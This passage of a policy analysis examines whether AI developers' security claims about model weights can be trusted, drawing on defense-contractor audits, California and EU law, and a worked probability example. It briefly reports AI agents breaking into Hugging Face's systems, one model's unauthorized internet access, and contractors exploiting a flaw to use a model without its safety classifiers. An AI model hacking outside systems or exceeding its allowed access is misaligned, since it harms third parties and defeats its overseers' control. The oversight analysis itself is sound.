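Outsiders examined parts of the summer's events. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to examine what the models had done in its network, and asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the models' behavior. The two research groups published a 91-page report, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed the warnings. Anthropic said it was also planning an independent review with METR.

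### Laws and pledges on outside checks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law, as enacted, does not require an audit, so the public has to rely on the developer's own description. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign government might not qualify.

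The European Union has more power to check developers' security. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, and that month it sent requests for information about security practices. It can also demand documents, impose fines, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer does not choose its examiner. The Act protects confidential information, so much of what a developer hands over may never become public. A developer's reply to a request for information is also still its own account unless the Commission verifies it.

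Illinois SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. How much they reveal about weight security will depend on whether auditors test the controls or mainly compare a company's documents with its published policy. It will also depend on whether developers choose and pay their own auditors, as defense contractors do with C3PAOs.

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

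Embedded evaluators could learn what a document review would miss, such as how many people can reach the model weights on a typical day and how often someone refuses a request for access. To do so, they would need security expertise, permission to inspect the relevant systems, and the freedom to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

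## How far the defense record applies to AI developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), used defense contractors as a case study for AI developers. It compared the DFARS clause with the rules that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, patient records and payment cards. The report found self-assessment and self-attestation insufficient on their own, and cited the Inspector General's 2019 audit as part of the evidence.

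Its other main example was health care. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects patient records, the government mostly relied on hospitals, insurers and others to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. Health care therefore showed the same pattern as defense. But Mitch and colleagues conceded that there was too little public data to tell which kind of oversight produces the best security. Frontier AI companies are also quite different from clinics and machine shops.

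### The case for the parallel

Much of the detail here is inferred from the defense record, because Mitch and colleagues did not compare contractors with AI developers point by point.

A contractor's IT manager graded her own work and decided what each requirement meant. Her company could lose business over a low score, and the chance of a government assessment in any year was probably below 1%. An AI developer's security staff are in a similar position. Their company benefits if customers and officials believe its model weights are secure, and no outsider routinely tests whether an intruder could copy them.

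Developers can also change their own security standards, which contractors could not do. Contracts bound them to the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which somebody else had written. A contractor that didn't want to pay for a second login factor could delay it or misreport it, but could not remove the requirement. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its own security standard eight days before announcing that it was applying that standard.

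State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) made a related complaint about OpenAI's classification of its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyberattack ability. OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold and ran the tests, which the article compared to a company issuing its own SOC 2, a report on security controls that normally comes from an independent accounting firm. The comparison is only partly relevant here because the classification concerns how dangerous the model is, not how well OpenAI guards it. A company also has less to gain from calling its product dangerous than from calling its network safe.

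Theft of weights is also easy to miss, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer with poor security may not notice the theft for months, if ever. Mitch and colleagues warned that companies racing to build better models may treat security as something that slows them down, particularly if they think their competitors are skimping on it.

### The case against it

Unlike AI developers, who protect their own model weights, defense contractors were protecting someone else's drawings. The administrator at Contractor D did not enforce encryption because he thought the information wasn't "sensitive enough". Staff at an AI company are unlikely to say this about its weights, which Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability". A developer that loses its weights may have given a competitor the product of an enormous investment.

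Developers can also afford to protect them. Mitch and colleagues accepted that many developers have significant money and technical expertise. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, more than many small contractors employ in total. Contractor H took more than 18 months to set up a second login factor on 200 workstations, and a frontier developer could not blame a similar delay on a lack of money or staff.

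Outsiders also pay attention to AI developers' policies. When Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy, a researcher at another organization publicly objected. Defense contractors did not normally have to send their system security plans even to the government, so very few people could object to anything in them.

Finally, developers have accepted expensive delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a model and might postpone it again in January. But OpenAI paused only after its models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic was worried that its model might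 be misused or take unauthorized actions. Neither delay is much evidence about whether someone could steal the weights.

The best of these arguments is that developers own their weights, but a developer's interest in protecting them goes only as far as its own losses. In a hypothetical case, a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $100 million control would cut the chance of theft by one percentage point. The control would save the developer an expected $50 million and society as a whole $550 million, so it would be worth buying for society but not for the developer. Mitch and colleagues made this argument without numbers, saying that market incentives may be too weak when most of the harm from a theft would fall on the public.

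Outside scrutiny is a limited safeguard because journalists and researchers can criticize only what they can see. The footnote was in a public document, but nobody outside Anthropic could see that its biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors, and the company took eleven months to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one case of unauthorized internet access dated from January 2026 and that Anthropic did not discover it until August.

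The small number of AI developers is a good reason to check them. The department could not visit 35,000 contractors, let alone 200,000. If there are ten frontier developers, assessing each one once a year would take fewer visits than DIBCAC made in its pilot year, though each visit would be much harder.

### Whether large contractors did better

If money and skilled staff are enough to make a company's claims reliable, large contractors should have done well in the government's checks. Most companies in the defense industry are small, but the checks favored larger ones, so they provide some evidence on this.

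Engel's figures are the most direct. Her large clients did much better than her smaller ones, but they still had only some of the 110 requirements fully in place: nearly 60%, which leaves about 45. Her averages imply that only about ten of her roughly 50 clients were large, so the 60% could easily be off by a lot.

DIBCAC's favorable results for its first 16 contractors, all large, are weaker evidence because the agency accepted plans of action as compliance. The Inspector General's audits did not break down their results by contractor size. The nine contractors drawn for the 2019 audit held about 375 contracts each on average, so at least some were substantial businesses. All nine whose networks the auditors tested initially lacked full multifactor authentication. Honeywell and Johnson Controls, both very large, have paid to settle cybersecurity cases under the False Claims Act, although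 a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

Size therefore seems to help, but it comes nowhere near guaranteeing that a company meets the standard. It probably also changes what goes wrong. A frontier developer is unlikely to lack a second login factor, and more likely to have an unnoticed gap in the coverage of a good control. At one contractor in the 2022 audit, for example, users could log back in with only a password for 72 hours. Anthropic's missing classifiers were the same kind of failure on a much larger scale. A company with more staff, vendors and computing clusters has more places for such gaps.

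### How much a claim should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows what a security claim is worth. Let p be the share of companies that truly meet a standard, and q the share of the rest that claim to meet it anyway. If every company that meets the standard says so, the chance that a claimant really does is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose 25 of 100 companies meet the standard (p = 0.25), and all 25 claim to. If 60 of the other 75 also claim to (q = 0.8), then 25 of the 85 claims are true. A company that claims to meet the standard therefore has a 0.29 chance of meeting it, compared with 0.25 for a company picked at random from the 100.

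If an outside assessor then checks the 85 claimants, passing 95% of those that meet the standard and 20% of those that don't, about 24 compliant companies and 12 noncompliant ones will pass. A company that passes therefore has a 0.66 chance of meeting the standard.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. In the table, the lenient assessor passes two-thirds of the companies that fall short, about as often as auditors in Gujarat reported a violation as compliant before the reforms. Both assessors pass 95% of the good companies, and q is 0.8 in both assessor columns.

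| Share that meet the standard (p) | Claim alone, q = 0.8 | Claim alone, q = 0.2 | Claim and lenient assessor | Claim and stricter assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

When q is 0.8, the claim raises the chance by at most six percentage points, whatever the value of p, so the result depends mostly on p. Someone convinced by the argument about rich, motivated developers might set p at 0.75 and end up at 0.79. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the developer's resources and motives, and the developer's statement about its security adds only four points.

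Of the things a government can change, the most important is how many bad companies get through, either because they make false claims or because an assessor passes them. Cutting q from 0.8 to 0.2 helps nearly as much as adding the stricter assessor, so penalties that deterred false claims could be almost as useful as inspections. If the assessor passed only 5% of the companies that fall short, the 0.66 would rise to 0.89. Wrongly failing more good companies makes little difference to someone relying on the certificate. If the assessor passed 75% of good companies instead of 95%, the 0.66 would fall only to 0.61, though the companies it wrongly failed would have reason to complain.

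Keeping wrong passes rare takes work, even when the checks are automated. Mitch and colleagues cited an evaluation of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards. Some tools did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

The defense record gives only rough guidance on p and q. None of Engel's clients met all 110 requirements, which suggests that p is near zero for perfect compliance. But contractors in the CyberSheath survey reported an average score of +51, so many of them were not claiming perfect compliance, and q may have been well below 0.8. There are too few AI developers for p to be a meaningful frequency, so it has to be a judgment about one company, and sensible people could differ widely on it.

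The calculation also treats the assessor's mistakes as unrelated to the company's. If a company forgets about a server and leaves it out of the documents it gives the assessor, both will miss it, and the true chance will be lower than 0.66.

### Seven tests for a security claim

The table lists tests for any developer's security claim. They are inferred from the failures in the defense record and are not an established standard. The last column applies them to the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) that its security program protects the weights of ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers. Anthropic has described its security in more detail than most developers, so readers have more to test.

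| Test | Reason from the defense record | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard | LOGZONE's score of 110 could be compared with a government score because both used the same requirements | Fails. Anthropic writes the standard and can change it |
| A stated boundary | A contractor could score 110 on one network and keep CUI on another | Mostly passes for attackers, less clear for systems |
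| Evidence for each control | A contractor could describe a control that did not work | Partly passes. There is a list of ten controls but no test results |
| An assessor the company did not choose | A company that picks and pays its assessor can look for a lenient one | Fails for weight security |
| Re-checks | A network can change soon after an assessment | Partly passes. Anthropic updates its own account |
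| Published failures | The department has not published the gaps between claimed and verified scores | Mostly passes |
| A cost for false statements | The False Claims Act made some false claims expensive | Partly passes. California can seek up to $1 million per violation |

A claim can fail every test and still be true. The tests show how much a reader has to take on trust.

Anthropic is clear about which attackers it excludes, but it is harder to tell which systems its claim covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows how a company can specify this. The page marks which of eight business products and programs fall within the scope of its SOC 2 audit and two international standards. But readers cannot tell from a tick beside ChatGPT Business whether an auditor looked at the research clusters where OpenAI keeps unreleased models.

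The test about assessors is the most likely to change soon. Johnson reported that Anthropic had embedded the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, giving them "employee-like access" to its models. Before 2019, no one inspected contractors this closely. But Anthropic invited them, and an evaluator with access to a model could spend months testing it for dangerous abilities without seeing the records that show who can copy its weights.

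Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, thezvi noted. That is more often than defense contractors are assessed, which is every three years, but Anthropic writes the report itself. A better re-check would repeat the same attack on the same security control after six months and compare the results.

Anthropic does best at publishing its failures. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's August report corrected an earlier one, which had rated a risk "very low". The same report described how a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models remotely. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's own monitoring missed the problem. The company contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside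 tip, and nobody took any model weights. These disclosures justify slightly more trust in Anthropic's candor and slightly less in its monitoring.

The cost of a false statement is still low. ILC paid $13 million, and $1 million would be a trivial expense for a developer on Anthropic's scale. In one of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketched, penalties for the worst violations, such as willful negligence, would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem.

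Developers that sell to the Defense Department may soon face security rules closer to those for other defense contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* describes a defense policy law that requires a security framework for the AI the department acquires, including model weights. The department must build it as an extension of its existing frameworks, including CMMC. Those developers would then have a standard they did not write, and they could be liable under the False Claims Act if they misreport their compliance. The framework would not cover developers that do no defense work. And because Phase 2 of CMMC is suspended, the department could end up extending a system in which companies mostly assess themselves.

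### Whether outside checks would help attackers

Developers can object that several of these tests involve publishing information that would help thieves. They would be right about some details. If a developer disclosed that six people can approve access to the weights and that one cluster has no limit on outgoing data, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to recruit and where to look. Even publishing only a "fail" could help an attacker choose which company to try first.

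An assessor can check a security control without publishing the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many security details are legitimately confidential, and proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to them. It defines four levels of audit, from a time-limited review of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A developer could publish the level of its audit without publishing the weaknesses found, much as the Defense Department's labels of Basic, Medium and High show how closely someone examined a contractor.

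State of AI made the same reply, proposing audits under non-disclosure agreements and pointing out that defense contractors handle more sensitive material. The defense record supports this reply. DIBCAC has examined contractors' networks since 2019 without publishing a list of their weak points, and the Inspector General described failures at about 20 contractors in two audits without naming the companies.

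Testing defenses against the most capable attackers may require a government assessor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends partnerships in which government red teams, groups that imitate an attacker, test a developer's defenses against the methods of foreign states and tell the developer what to fix. A private auditor is unlikely to know those methods as well, and staff with security clearances could use intelligence that a developer never sees. Under the strictest plan by Mitch and colleagues, a regulator would receive the red team's results and publish a yearly summary without company names. The regulator could also publicly name a developer that failed to comply and describe the violation.

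This kind of secrecy has its own risks. The same intelligence services would want a regulator's file on every developer's weak points, so assessors should leave the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. The public also has to trust that the regulator will act. Mitch and colleagues noted that the number of staff investigating HIPAA cases fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while incidents and complaints rose.

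A developer could publish who carried out its security assessment, who chose the assessor, which systems the assessment covered, when it took place, and whether the company passed. Publishing these facts would carry little risk because they wouldn't show a thief how to get in. A company that failed could delay announcing the result until it had fixed the problem, up to a deadline set by the regulator.
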